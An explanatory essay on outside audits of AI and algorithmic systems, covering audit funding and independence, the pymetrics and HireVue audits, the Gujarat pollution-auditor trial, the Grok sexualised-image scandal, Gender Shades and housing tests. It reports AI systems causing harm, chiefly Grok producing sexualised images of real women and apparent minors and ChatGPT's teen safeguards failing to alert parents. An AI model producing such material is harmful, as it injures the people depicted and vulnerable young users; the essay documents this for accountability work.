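### A checklist for judging a published audit

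If an audit fails on the first or fourth question, readers should distrust its percentages, though the individual failures it documents may still be real.

1. Does it name the product, the dates, the settings and how the auditors reached it?
2. Who chose the target, who paid, and who could change or stop the report?
3. Did the auditors write down what counted as a failure before they began?
4. What is the main figure a percentage of, how large was the sample, and where did the questions or cases come from?
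5. Did a second person score the answers independently, and how often did the two agree?
6. Which innocent explanations did the auditors test?
7. Could the company have recognised the test?
8. Did the company have a fair chance to reply, and do the auditors answer its best objection?
9. Is there enough detail for someone else to repeat the work?
10. Has the system changed since the test?

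## Paying for audits without losing independence

The invented audit of the council's chatbot took five weeks and cost £6,000. Nearly all of that would go on people's time, perhaps like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two researchers, 20 days between them at £180 a day | £3,600 |
| Benefits adviser, five days at £200 a day | £1,000 |
| Lawyer, to read the chatbot's terms and the draft report | £600 |
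| Partial retest after repairs | £400 |
| Checking the Polish translations | £300 |
| Phones, accounts and computing | £100 |

Scoring costs rise fastest as a test grows. If two people each spend two minutes on every answer, 400 answers take them about 27 hours between them. The 151,872 answers that Dewey Digital collected before the midterms would take about 10,000 hours, more than five years of one person's work. Auditors running large tests therefore have to score a sample or use an AI model and check its work. Those who rely on volunteers also have to recruit and support them, and a single lawsuit can cost more than everything else.

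Auditors rarely publish prices. One exception is Northeastern University's contract with pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants, which set a price of $104,465 for a four-month audit in 2020. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their own audits as small and inexpensive but give no figures. They attribute the low cost to their experience from several hundred audits and assessments, which a new group would not have.

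### What each source of money can influence

| Source | Choice of target | Method | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Strong, because grants follow the foundation's themes | Usually weak | Weak for one report, but the auditor may want another grant |
| Members | Members favour their own grievances | Weak | Members may dislike a report that clears a company they distrust |
| Public grants | The ministry writes the call and may leave out its own systems | Moderate, through grant rules | The ministry may delay or keep the report |
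| The audited company | Strong | Strong, because it also controls access | Strong, unless the contract prevents it |
| A levy on the industry | Whoever distributes the money | Whoever distributes the money | Whoever distributes the money |
| A share of a deployment's budget | Fixed in advance | The deployer, through access and timing | The deployer, unless the funder's contract prevents it |

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, expect an auditor chosen by the company to be lenient in the hope of being hired again. An auditor appointed by a public body has more reason to do good work, but must be hired through slow tendering. These are idealised types, and the paper notes that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting.

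Public money can fund adversarial work. The United States, for example, gives grants to groups that test landlords for discrimination. But public grants are poorly suited to audits of the ministry that awards them. Under a levy, companies pay whether or not anyone audits them, so they can't use their payments to reward a friendly auditor. They can still lobby over the rate and who runs the fund.

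If audits are funded by a share of the deployment budget, the money for them grows with the project. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that less than 0.5% of it is for oversight and governance. That is at most about $21 million, enough for roughly 200 audits at the pymetrics price if it were spent on nothing else. But managers of a late project will be tempted to cut the audit first, so the funder should hold the audit money separately.

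### Two audits that companies paid for

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' video interviews and games. It hired the consultancy ORCAA to examine the software's fairness and another firm to examine its validity, partly to build trust, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case, and warned that this case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. HireVue (2021) still called it a "representative use case" when announcing the results. It defended that description to The Markup, saying the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take.

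ORCAA's work did lead to changes. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring, and analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. It is unclear whether this helped the candidates, since a person no longer reviews those answers. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which repairs it had made.

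Readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI for bias, accused HireVue of turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing.

The pymetrics contract gave the auditors more protection. The company could read the report 30 days before publication and ask the university to remove proprietary information, but could not otherwise edit it or limit its circulation. If the findings were bad, the company could start repairs and have the report mention them. Either side had to give 90 days' notice to end the contract, which made it hard to cancel the four-month project after bad findings. Christo Wilson, who led the audit, had to promise not to work for a competitor. In *Algorithm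 Audits*, Wilson published these agreements with a lightly redacted report and stated that the company did not know in advance which tests the team would run.

The audit's weakness was its scope. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues asked five questions about pymetrics's own fairness claims. The main one was whether the company's code enforced the American "four-fifths rule" before a model went into use. Under this rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. They concluded that the code enforced the rule. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, though the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

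*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later examined what happened to real applicants, using about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But American guidelines apply the rule job by job. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below four-fifths and a gap that was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to these positions.

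Both results can be right. The company's code tested each model on a balanced group of past players, but applicants for a particular job may differ from that group. The two studies also used different cut-offs for a recommendation. An auditor who had looked at live outcomes in 2020 might have found the problem six years earlier. Bommasani and colleagues also obtained their data from pymetrics, under an agreement that barred the company from editing, restricting or vetoing the research. So a company can supply the evidence without controlling the findings, provided the auditor chooses the question.

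### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit, and until 2009 each one hired and paid its own auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors evidently often skipped some measurements.

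Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random 233 of them came under new rules, and the other 240 kept the old ones:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
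- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

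Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring better firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, a 28% cut according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator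 rarely threatened closure or cut off power unless a plant was far over the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. They also warn that the back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period. In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms across the state. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee.

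### How far the result carries over to AI

AI audits that a law requires and the company pays for closely resemble the audits that Duflo and colleagues studied. An AI company that can choose its auditor has the same reason to prefer a lenient one, and an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the work has the same reason to skip some of it. The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, and these would suit audits that involve code or internal records.

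Randomly assigning auditors to targets would stop a tenants' charity from following up its own tenants' complaints, and being able to do so is the main advantage of a field audit. A funder could instead let the charity choose the target and assign only the back-checker at random.

A chatbot audit is also harder to back-check than a chimney measurement, because the chatbot may answer differently after an update. The checker should therefore rescore a sample of the saved answers to test the auditor's judgement, and ask the chatbot some of the questions again within a few days to test how the auditor collected the answers. Accuracy-based pay schemes have to penalise mistakes in both directions, because although the Gujarat auditors were tempted to hide violations, a campaign group may be tempted to exaggerate them.

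The cut in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI audits, because Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down. An accurate report on the benefits chatbot may change nothing if no authority can penalise the council or the software firm.

### Audits that stayed private

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty audits across the Global South in a decade, and between ten and fifteen under their strictest definition. They found none in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The three academic audits they found in South Asia were all in India and tested commercial face and speech recognition services rather than public systems.

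There are far fewer audits than the 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America, but the two numbers can't be used to calculate an audit rate. The 234 cover one region and may include systems no longer in use, while the audits cover five regions and include commercial products. The number of audits also depends on what counts as an audit. Adding Eticas's own thirteen lighter assessments and more than a dozen by GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, would more than double it.

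The public can read only one of the three full audits Eticas completed in Latin America. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned and published that audit, which examined Robot Laura, a system that predicts which hospital patients in Brazil will deteriorate. In records from one hospital, the system's alerts about patients aged 18 to 39 were right 68% of the time for men but only 39% for women. The institutions that commissioned the child-risk audit and a later audit of a national job-matching system never released them.

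Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that development banks and foundations should require independent evaluation of the AI they fund, and should write publication of the results into the contract before there are any findings to suppress. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year in dedicated funding for AI in international development. To their knowledge, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding.

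Experience in medicine gives the proposal some support. After journal editors made registration a condition of publication in 2005, clinical trial registrations tripled within two years. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. Better standard treatment may explain part of that fall, since it makes a new drug's benefit harder to show.

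The audit of the child-risk model is a less encouraging example of how funders behave. The international institution that had paid for the model prompted the audit, but the report stayed private. A funder shares the embarrassment when its project fails, so it should not be able to block publication either. Audit requirements can also fail because companies don't comply. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but by November 2024 Gerchick (2025) could find public audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though the law may not have applied to all the others.

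A publication clause may lead a ministry to refuse the audit or narrow its questions. The funder has the most leverage before it releases the money, so it should settle both the clause and the audit's scope then. The clause could borrow from the pymetrics contract, with a fixed period to check for personal data and security risks, after which the auditor may publish.

Eticas has a financial interest in this advice. The Eticas Foundation published the paper, its commercial arm sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. The paper discloses both facts. This interest is a reason to want actual prices before accepting that audits are cheap, but it doesn't undermine the case for publication.

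### Whether foundation money brings its own bias

AI Forensics names Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the Limelight Foundation as its core funders. Critics argue that such groups investigate whatever their donors already dislike. This is a plausible criticism of how they choose targets, because auditors soon learn which proposals win grants. It is a much weaker objection to a particular result, because anyone with the questions and the saved answers can check it.

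Foundations can also neglect field audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard examined three large philanthropic initiatives on AI in the public interest, including one with $500 million in pledges. They knew of no condition requiring independent evaluation of systems in use, and the grants went to work such as policy research, advocacy and journalism. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership of grants and credits for using Anthropic's models. A health charity that depends on those credits would have an obvious reason not to commission a critical audit of Claude.

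Auditors should therefore disclose free computing and model credits as well as cash, with the amounts and any conditions. Mixed funding helps if the auditor could survive the loss of any one funder, but three foundations with similar aims are less of a safeguard than a mix of one foundation, membership dues and a public grant. Publishing the method before the test begins makes it harder to adjust the scoring to please a donor. These measures don't show which systems the auditor chose not to audit, so it can also publish its criteria for choosing targets and a yearly list of the proposals it turned down, with reasons.

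## What audits have changed

Instacart dropped its price tests in December 2025, soon after the volunteers' screenshots came out. This is one of the clearest links between an audit and a change, because each shopper sees only one price and could hardly have found the others alone. The effect of counting Grok's pictures of undressed women is much harder to judge, because the pictures were public posts that victims, reporters and ministers saw without any auditor's help.

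An audit is more likely to have caused a change if it came first and the change matches something that only the audit had found. A comparison with similar unaudited companies would be stronger evidence, but researchers seldom have one.

### Grok in 2026

*Live Coverage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) is a dated log of the affair, kept for the news site Futurism. Most entries up to 14 January come from it.

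| Date | Audits and counts | Press, governments and X |
|---|---|---|
| 28–31 December 2025 | | Requests to undress women take off on X |
| 2 January 2026 | | The press reports sexualised images of children. India gives X 72 hours to explain what it has done. French prosecutors promise an investigation |
| 3 January | | Malaysia's regulator announces an investigation |
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes Bouchaud's report | The British regulator Ofcom contacts X. The European Commission calls the images illegal |
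| 7 January | Researcher Genevieve Oh's count appears: about 6,700 sexualised images an hour | |
| 9 January | | X limits image editing to paying users |
| 11 January | | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | | X says Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
| 20 January | AI Forensics publishes its second measurement | |
| 22 January | The New York Times and CCDH publish their estimates | |
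| 26 January | | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 23 November | | Oregon and Virginia announce lawsuits |
| 2 December | | The EU ban on nudification apps starts to apply |

India, France and Malaysia acted before anyone had published a large count of Grok's sexualized images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) mentions that France had just opened an investigation. The New York Times (2026) wrote that the images had "earlier prompted" investigations in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States. The Times's estimate and CCDH's came out eight days after X's main restriction, so neither can have caused it.

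Bouchaud's report could have contributed to X's restrictions on Grok, since it appeared four days before the first one and newspapers picked it up at once. But X was also under heavy pressure from governments that week. According to Indicator (2026), the Commission told X to keep relevant documents until the end of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that California was also investigating by the time of the second restriction.

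Bouchaud's report stood apart for finding Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among Grok's images as well as sexual material, but X's announcement of 14 January dealt only with the sexual material. X would probably have restricted Grok in January even without any of these counts.

The audits were more useful after the restrictions. AI Forensics' second measurement quantified how far the images on X had declined. Reporters at Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge had already found that Grok's separate app and website still undressed people, but a few successful requests can't show how much has changed. The suspected images of minors that AI Forensics reported in France also went to Point de Contact, an organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise under the Digital Services Act.

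Thirty-five US attorneys general also wrote to xAI in January, when California already had an investigation under way. There is little reason to credit the letter to any single audit.

The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. It said that these risks "seem to have materialised" (quoted in Law Society of Ireland, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026). A count of images supports that statement, but the alleged breach lies largely in X's own paperwork. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, more than ten months after the investigation began. Data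 protection authorities in Ireland and Britain opened their own investigations in February. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026), they are asking whether Grok processed people's personal data lawfully. The number of sexualised images matters less to that question.

Tech Policy Press (2026) credits the scandal as a whole with bringing the European Parliament and the member states together on the nudification ban. The timing helped, because they were already amending the AI Act and could add a ban to that bill. AI Forensics had sent recommendations to EU lawmakers in January, but so many others were calling for action that we can't tell how much of the credit it deserves.

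Writers kept citing the auditors' figures after the story left the news, but they dropped the caveats. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images that probably show children could be several thousand too high, but Vergnolle reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes CCDH's three million sexualised images as "explicit", although the count included images of people in swimwear. The Independent's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X* (2026) reported that more than half of AI-generated images on X showed people with their clothes digitally removed, but Bouchaud had measured how many of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire, whatever they wore in the original. A company's lawyers will look for errors like these, so auditors should ask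 for corrections even when the mistake makes their finding sound stronger.

### How a test becomes evidence

American states have no general law requiring chatbots to be safe, but they do forbid companies from misleading consumers. A state can therefore compare a company's claim about its safeguards with the results of a test. The test has to cover the same product, while the company was making the claim. If the state wants penalties for wilful conduct, it also has to show what the company knew. An auditor who sends findings to a company before publishing them creates a dated record of that knowledge, which matters if the company then repeats the claim.

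*Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) describes how the two states use this approach against SpaceX, which now owns X and the former xAI. Virginia alleges in a single count that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and concealed what Grok was likely to produce. Oregon makes three claims: that the companies advertised qualities Grok and X lacked, that they hid known defects, and that some design choices were unconscionable, a claim that could succeed even if every public statement was true.

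Oregon can seek up to $25,000 per wilful violation, and Virginia up to $2,500, so the total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Oregon is separately seeking at least $2.035 billion from OpenAI. Reaching that minimum through $25,000 penalties alone would take 81,400 violations. No scripted test can supply such a number, because a failure rate doesn't show how many people in Oregon saw the claim or were harmed by the failure.

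Tests often match companies' claims only loosely. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, shows this well because it puts advertising and test results almost side by side. The table includes one example from that lawsuit and one from each of the Oregon cases. The last column lists answers a company could give, whether or not it has.

| What the company said | Evidence that bears on it | A possible answer |
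|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Teens has stronger safeguards and links to a parent's account | Testers raised suicide and self-harm, and no alert reached the parent | The testers set up the accounts wrongly, or an update has since fixed the fault |
| Elon Musk knew of "literally zero" nude images of minors made by Grok | Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire | A bikini is not nudity, and the statement concerns only what Musk knew |
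| ChatGPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers | The 45% pools several companies' products, and nobody takes the slogan literally |

The first row is the strongest because the promise is specific and easy to check. The last is the weakest because Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) takes the 45% from a study led by European broadcasters, and a rate for ChatGPT alone would have supported it better. Auditors who expect their work to reach a court should report each product separately and keep a full record of every answer, since the state may need someone to testify about how the test worked.

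To test a company's promise, an audit also needs data from after the promise was made. CCDH's sample of Grok's images ends on 8 January, so it can't show that X broke the promise it made on 14 January.

It is also unclear how much the states rely on the auditors. CCDH says that Virginia is using its research and that *Fake Friend* is helping Oregon against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America. But CCDH has an interest in the claim, because it cites its results when asking the public for donations. Some of the most damaging figures in Oregon's Grok complaint came from elsewhere, and a US senator had already published them. Oregon alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports in 2025, and that over 90% initially lacked the details needed to act on them.

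In response to the Grok lawsuits, a company spokesperson said the company acts against accounts and notifies law enforcement when users try to bypass its safeguards. That puts the blame on users and doesn't address the allegation that the companies never built adequate safeguards. Neither case has reached a judgment.

The tenant who got a wrong answer about housing benefit could not easily use this route, because the council doesn't sell its chatbot to tenants and may never have promised them that it was accurate. An auditor would do better to look at what the software firm promised the council.

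### Oregon against OpenAI

Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November 2026, more than a year after CCDH published *Fake Friend*. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) refers to "multiple studies" showing that ChatGPT exposes children to harmful messages about self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. These are largely the subjects CCDH's invented teenagers had raised.

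The overlap doesn't show that CCDH prompted the lawsuit. Florida had already sued in June, and eight states had sued in October. In OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield attributes the suit to incidents across the country and concern that technology was outpacing consumer protection. OpenAI would probably have been sued over reports of young people's deaths even without a campaign group's test.

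Rayfield also said that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit. Outside tests can help a state most in such cases. A grieving family can prove what ChatGPT told their child, but not that the same safeguard fails for other children, and tests on fresh accounts are better evidence of that. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) says that the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media reported in October that the teen version's guardrails did not work as promised. Oregon's complaint alleges the same kind of failure, saying that parents got no alert when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm. CCDH's newer test, *Safety Not Found*, also found this kind of failure, but Newsroom America reported those results six days after Oregon had sued.

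OpenAI replied to Oregon much as it had to the other states, pointing to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. It also said it wanted industry-wide policies. This is a weak answer, because the complaint was that the safeguards don't work. OpenAI would do better to publish how often its alerts reach parents.

### The follow-up to Gender Shades

The best-known attempt to measure an audit's effect concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

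| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error rate for lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, were still making about as many errors on darker-skinned women in 2018 as the three named companies had made a year earlier. This is what one would expect if being named had pushed those three to act.

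The comparison is incomplete, though, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. They may have improved as well, from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, and could have tuned their products to that test. Still, this is better evidence than anything in the Grok case, where there is no comparison with a similar product that was neither audited nor criticised.

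The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a much larger test in December 2019, covering 189 algorithms from 99 developers and about 18 million photographs. For many algorithms, the rate of false matches was 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others, though a few showed hardly any difference. NIST tested whether software mistakes one person for another, which is a different task from guessing gender, so its results can't confirm or refute the improvements that Raji and Buolamwini measured. But they show that large racial gaps remained common in face recognition well after those three companies had updated their products.

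In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year. The audits had supplied critics with figures for two years, but the protests better explain the timing.

### What effective audits have in common

Birhane and colleagues conclude that only some audits lead to accountability. Academic audits tend to bring the most visible changes when the auditors publicly name a company or product and when news outlets, campaigners and regulators take up the findings. Campaign groups and lawyers can keep pressing for a specific change long after publication.

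They also report several successes by Foxglove, the British legal non-profit. In August 2020, the Home Office dropped an algorithm for sorting visa applications after Foxglove and a migrants' rights group took it to court. It did so before a judge had heard the case, and the link between the lawsuit and the decision is strong. That month the government also abandoned an algorithm that had set school-leavers' A-level grades, but Foxglove's legal challenge was one of several pressures, along with days of student protests and a similar reversal in Scotland the week before.

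Birhane and colleagues warn that impact is hard to detect and measure, and they define it generously enough to include media coverage. An audit of a subject that already angers people will attract reporters and regulators more easily, so publicity may partly reflect change that was coming anyway. Naming the company still makes sense, because a finding about "chatbots" gives no particular firm a reason to act.

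Remedies that take little work also come faster. After an audit of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures used to train and test AI, its creators withdrew it. Microsoft discontinued a collection of celebrity faces after a Financial Times investigation. Neither step required repairing a product that people were using.

### Narrow fixes

X first responded to the Grok scandal by limiting the image editor to paying customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that critics called this "insulting". X's second response went further, but its main change covered Grok's account on X, and Gizmodo reported that testers could later still get the separate app to undress people. Marsh had predicted that X would probably tweak the chatbot and leave the wider problem of non-consensual nudity on the platform alone. Months later,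 International Business Times UK reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

As with Grok's app, an auditor who repeats only the original test can miss problems that a narrow fix leaves in place. After the benefits chatbot is repaired, the auditor should also check whether the software firm has fixed the same fault for other councils that use its product.

OpenAI added alerts as a safeguard, but they then failed. It announced parental controls in September 2025, a month after *Fake Friend* but only a week after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. The lawsuit is the more likely cause. More than a year later, testers still had not received the alerts they expected. CCDH also told New York City Council that when OpenAI described a new model as safer, CCDH's own tests gave worse results, according to Newsroom America's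 *Media Monitor* (2026). That comparison, too, is sound only if CCDH used the same prompts and scoring both times.

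## How other fields give outsiders a role in inspection

When campaign groups found that ChatGPT's alerts failed to reach parents, no law obliged OpenAI to answer them or to let them see why. Outside inspectors of housing, public works, consumer markets and prisons have stronger rights. Raji and colleagues compare audit systems in many fields, mostly in the United States, by five design features:

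1. Choice of target: who decides what to audit, and against which standard.
2. Independence: who selects and pays the auditor, and how long the same auditor stays.
3. Privileges: what access and legal protection the auditor gets.
4. Professional standards: training, accreditation and rules of method.
5. Action after the audit: who has to publish, repair or punish.

The evidence is strongest on independence. Besides the Gujarat trial, Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners choose lenient inspectors when they can. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were also more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. On standards, one study found that food inspectors disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code to the same observed conditions. Training and peer review made them more consistent.

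Every third-party system in the comparison gives auditors some access to confidential information, which AI auditors mostly lack. Raji and colleagues also suspect that the features depend on one another, so access may achieve little if the auditor isn't independent. Each of the four models below is strong on some features and weak on others.

| | US housing tests | Indian social audits | UK super-complaints | Detention visits |
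|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | The group | Every village council, on a schedule | The group, within a legal test | The visiting body |
| Independence | Private groups, many on federal grants | A separate unit, paid from public money | The group's own money | Guaranteed by treaty, paid by the state |
| Privileges | A right to sue, but no special access | Official records | A guaranteed answer, but no special access | Entry, records and private interviews |
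| Standards | Tester training and grant rules | Training and standard forms | Criteria for designation | Members with relevant expertise |
| Action afterwards | Settlement or lawsuit | Public hearing and recovery of money | Published reply with reasons | Authorities must consider the recommendations |

### Housing tests in the United States

In a typical housing test, two people with similar incomes and families, one Black and one white, separately ask a landlord about the same flat and write down what they are told. A local non-profit picks the landlord and trains the testers. The testers see only what any customer would see, but they may be able to sue over it.

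In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a housing tester could sue over false information even though she never intended to rent. A company with two apartment complexes near Richmond, Virginia, had told Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, that it had no vacancies, while telling a white tester that it did. Coleman could sue because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, whatever their race. The white tester could not sue on that basis because he had heard the truth. The group behind the test could sue if it proved that the company's conduct had impaired its counselling service and drained its resources.

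The Court has since made it harder for such groups to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), it called *Havens* an unusual case and wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" (the right to bring a case). A group that only tests and publishes now has a weak claim to standing, while one that also advises tenants can still argue that discrimination disrupts its daily work.

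Federal grants let these groups work on a large scale. Congress approved a $3 million pilot in 1987 and made the programme permanent in 1992, according to *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a lawsuit by Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and National Fair Housing Alliance against the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The plaintiffs say that private groups handle about three quarters of the country's housing complaints. They also quote a 2011 HUD study, which found that cases backed by a grant-funded group were much more likely to end in conciliation or an official finding against the landlord. Part of that difference must come from selection, since the groups drop weak complaints first. But the screening saves the government work, and hardly any cases without a group's backing had evidence from testers.

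Federal funding for these groups has become unreliable. According to the plaintiffs, HUD tried to cancel 78 grants in February 2025 and then held up new ones, and federal courts intervened both times. In July 2026 HUD announced its plans for the $56 million that Congress had provided for 2025. The plaintiffs say that five awards would take $46 million of it, including $25 million for a single law school, and that the rest would go to state or local enforcement. Grants for private investigations, which normally take about two thirds of the budget, would get nothing. HUD offers such grants in its next round, but the plaintiffs say these won't start until July 2027 and that many groups will not survive the wait. This is one side's account, but HUD itself writes in a grant notice that Congress considers a network of such groups essential to the department's fair housing work.

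Paired tests can also be used on AI systems, as the earlier comparison of English and Polish answers showed. Housing groups already use their legal rights to challenge AI systems. In 2023 Open Communities, a non-profit near Chicago, sued a property manager over a leasing chatbot that allegedly turned away people with housing vouchers, and the case ended in a settlement.

AI auditors would have the same right to sue as housing testers only where a law gives them a right that the system can violate. A landlord's chatbot that gives a Black tester false information about vacancies probably breaks the Fair Housing Act. But if a council's chatbot misstates housing benefit to a tester who isn't claiming any, nobody has been harmed yet, and a court may see even less injury if a script sent the question under an invented name. Lawmakers could address this by giving everyone a right to accurate answers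 from official chatbots. If AI auditors relied on grants from a single department, they would be open to the same disruption as the housing groups.

### India's social audits

India's 2005 rural employment law guaranteed paid manual work to rural households that asked for it, and put village assemblies in charge of auditing the projects. Few villages could do this unaided, so the state of Andhra Pradesh set up a unit to help them. Afridi and Iversen (2014), in *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, describe the process:

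1. The audit team requests wage lists and project documents from the local administration.
2. It recruits villagers who are entitled to work under the scheme and trains them for two days.
3. Over about a week, the teams visit the workers on the wage lists to check what they did and were paid. They also inspect the building sites.
4. At a public hearing for the whole subdistrict, the auditors read out the complaints and the officials, who must attend, answer them.
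5. The officer in charge of the hearing records who was responsible for each confirmed irregularity.

All this cost between 0.5% and 1% of what the state spent on the scheme. The mix of villagers and trained auditors mattered. In the first round, villagers filed 80% of the complaints about wages, while the audit teams filed 80% of those about building materials. Workers know whether their wages arrived but may not know how much gravel a road needs. By the third round, villagers had learned enough to file more complicated complaints about materials.

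Repeated audits did not reduce the number of irregularities. Afridi and Iversen followed 300 village councils through as many as three audits between 2006 and 2010. The average number of confirmed complaints rose from 5.1 in the first audit to 6.3 in the third, and complaints about materials rose from 0.4 to 1.1. After adjusting for local conditions and trends over time, they found that the amount of money involved in each wage irregularity fell modestly. They suspect officials switched to kinds of theft that were harder to detect.

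In a published comment on the paper, the economist Dilip Mookherjee objected that complaint counts can't show whether audits work, because a good audit raises the count by catching more theft and lowers it by discouraging theft. Yearly audits of a chatbot have the same problem if the questions improve each time, which is another reason to keep some questions fixed.

By late 2013 the audits in the eight districts had identified 107,387 irregularities involving 722 million rupees, but officials had recovered only 12.8% of the money, and fewer than 1% of the cases had ended in dismissal or criminal action. Recovery ranged from 3% in Warangal district to 35% in Medak, so some administrations evidently tried much harder than others. Afridi and Iversen suggest that a public hearing may shame a village's own field assistant but have little effect on senior officials who live elsewhere.

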